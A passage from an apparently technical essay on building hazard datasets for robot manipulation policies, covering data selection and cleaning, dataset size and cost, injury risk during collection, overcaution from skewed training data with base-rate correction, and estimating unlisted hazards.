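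Engineers also have to ask whether the data would help. If the policy could save the pan only in the first tenth of a second, more recordings might not help much, and a rule against carrying hot oil would work better.

The chance of mishandling is the easiest of the three numbers to measure, because engineers can start the policy in simulated near-hazard states and count how often it mishandles them. It also changes with every round of training. Gandhi and colleagues' second round of crashes came from their own classifier's mistakes, and Zheng and colleagues also used their own policy's failures. The driving results support choosing data that targets a policy's weaknesses, but not keeping only the most extreme cases, since Waymo's behaviour cloning did worse when trained on the hardest 1% of scenes than on the hardest 10%.

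Automatic data cleaning could undo some of this selection. Ye and colleagues ran quality checks on more than 10,200 hours of robot recordings and marked about 135 hours for exclusion. The checks flag sudden jumps in motion, extreme values and mismatches between the robot's state and its recorded action. Most of the flagged data is probably faulty, but an emergency stop may look like a sudden jump, and a runtime safety filter that overrides a command could make the recorded action differ from the robot's movement. Engineers should check the excluded recordings for near misses before deleting them.

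### How much is enough?

The published amounts of data range from 50 robot recoveries per task to FailSafe's 131,000 simulated pairs for three tasks. How much a robot needs depends largely on what its policy can already do. A robot that can lower a spoon gently to the table may need only a few examples to do the same with a knife, fewer than a robot that has never put anything down gently.

In Ge and colleagues' tests, raising the number of human recoveries from 300 to 800 increased successes from 68 to 72 out of 80, a difference that could be due to chance. The practical approach is to add recordings in batches and stop when results no longer improve from near-hazard states that were not in the training data.

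Collecting the data may take less time than testing. At Ge and colleagues' rates, 50 robot recoveries take about an hour and 300 human ones about 35 minutes. Collecting both sets for each of 50 hazards would take roughly 80 hours, compared with the 1,500 hours estimated earlier for testing that many hazards on a real arm.

The injury risk depends on who or what makes the mistakes. Simulated failures put nobody at risk. Filming people moves the risk from bystanders to the demonstrator, who should use a blunt knife when performing several hundred recoveries an hour. Letting the robot fail by itself, as RECAP does, is the most dangerous option. If a policy mishandled half of its first 600 attempts, it could hit a mannequin's hand 300 times.

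### When the robot becomes too cautious

Adding hazard data can make a robot worse at ordinary work. When Ge and colleagues left the correction signal on all the time, success from normal starts fell from 80 to 70 per cent. When Zheng and colleagues raised α from 1 to 5, success at stacking cubes fell from 84.7 to 76 per cent.

A curated dataset also makes hazards look more common than they are. Suppose half of the napkins in the training data hide a knife, compared with one in 10,000 at home. Suppose too that a slight bulge is twice as common when there is a knife inside. A model that learned from this dataset would give a bulging napkin a 67 per cent chance of hiding a knife, but the real chance at home is about 0.02 per cent.

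The robot should still stop at fairly low probabilities. If an injury is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, stopping is worthwhile when the probability is above about 0.1 per cent. The bulge alone implies a lower probability, so stopping for it would be too cautious. But if the outline of a handle shows through the cloth, and such outlines are 100 times as common with a knife inside as without one, the real chance of a knife is about 1 per cent and the robot should stop. Engineers can keep the extra knives in the training data, correct the estimated probabilities for the real rate of knives, and then set the stopping threshold according to how much worse an injury is than a needless stop.

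This correction works for a separate recogniser or gate because engineers can adjust the probability it outputs. It is much harder to apply to a policy that turns images directly into movements, which is a good reason to keep the decision to recover separate from the recovery itself.

### Hazards missing from the list

A curated dataset covers only hazards that someone thought of, and sometimes omits some of those. FailSafe's method can disturb a movement vertically, but its finished data contain no vertical errors for picking or stacking. Counting the recordings in each category would reveal this gap, but would not reveal hazards missing from the list of categories.

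Real practice can turn up hazards that nobody listed, but only during tasks that pass the screen.

Engineers can estimate how a policy would handle an unlisted hazard by leaving a listed one out of training. With 50 categories, they could train on 49, test on the fiftieth and repeat with a different category left out. Lin and colleagues ran a milder test, with new objects but familiar kinds of arm error, in which their corrector raised OpenVLA-OFT's average success from 53.3 to 70.7 per cent. If a policy did well with spills and reaching hands but failed whenever blades were left out, its makers would have reason to expect trouble with other unlisted hazards.

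A log of near misses can also show how incomplete the list is. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next near miss will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of near misses. If a fleet logged 200 near misses and 12 kinds occurred only once, that chance is about 12/200, or 6 per cent. The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, so a log from rooms that staff had cleared of knives would give too low a figure for a family kitchen.
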